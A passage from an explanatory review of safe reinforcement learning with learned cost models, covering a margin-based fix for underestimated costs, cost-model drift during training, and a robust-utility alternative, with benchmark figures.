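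To fix this, they require unsafe runs to score above a positive number δ instead of above 0. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail than standard training does, but not that the tail is heavy enough. In the example, adding 1 to the score of the bad runs would leave the average at −1.2. In the experiments, δ = 1 worked best, a much smaller value did too little, and δ = 2 made the agents overcautious. They could compare these values because the benchmark provides the true cost, which a designer who needs to learn the cost won't have.

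Another remedy is to train the standard method against a stricter limit. On the Goal task, Li and colleagues found that this lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance of safety and reward than their method. It is also hard to choose how much stricter to make the limit, since the people who label the runs never state the limit as a number.

The cost model can become less accurate as the policy changes, because the new policy produces behaviour that was rare in the original data. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only once, before the agent started learning, the true cost ended at 22.7 on the Goal task and 37.5 on the Push task, both over the limit. Collecting a few new labels during training lowered these to 18.5 and 34.9. Li and colleagues also assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so judgments from real people would add more error.

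*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such errors by training against the worst objective within a fixed distance of the estimated one. The designer has to choose that distance, and the method protects only against errors within it. If the cost model misses some kind of harm entirely, a designer who doesn't know this has no obvious way to choose a large enough distance.
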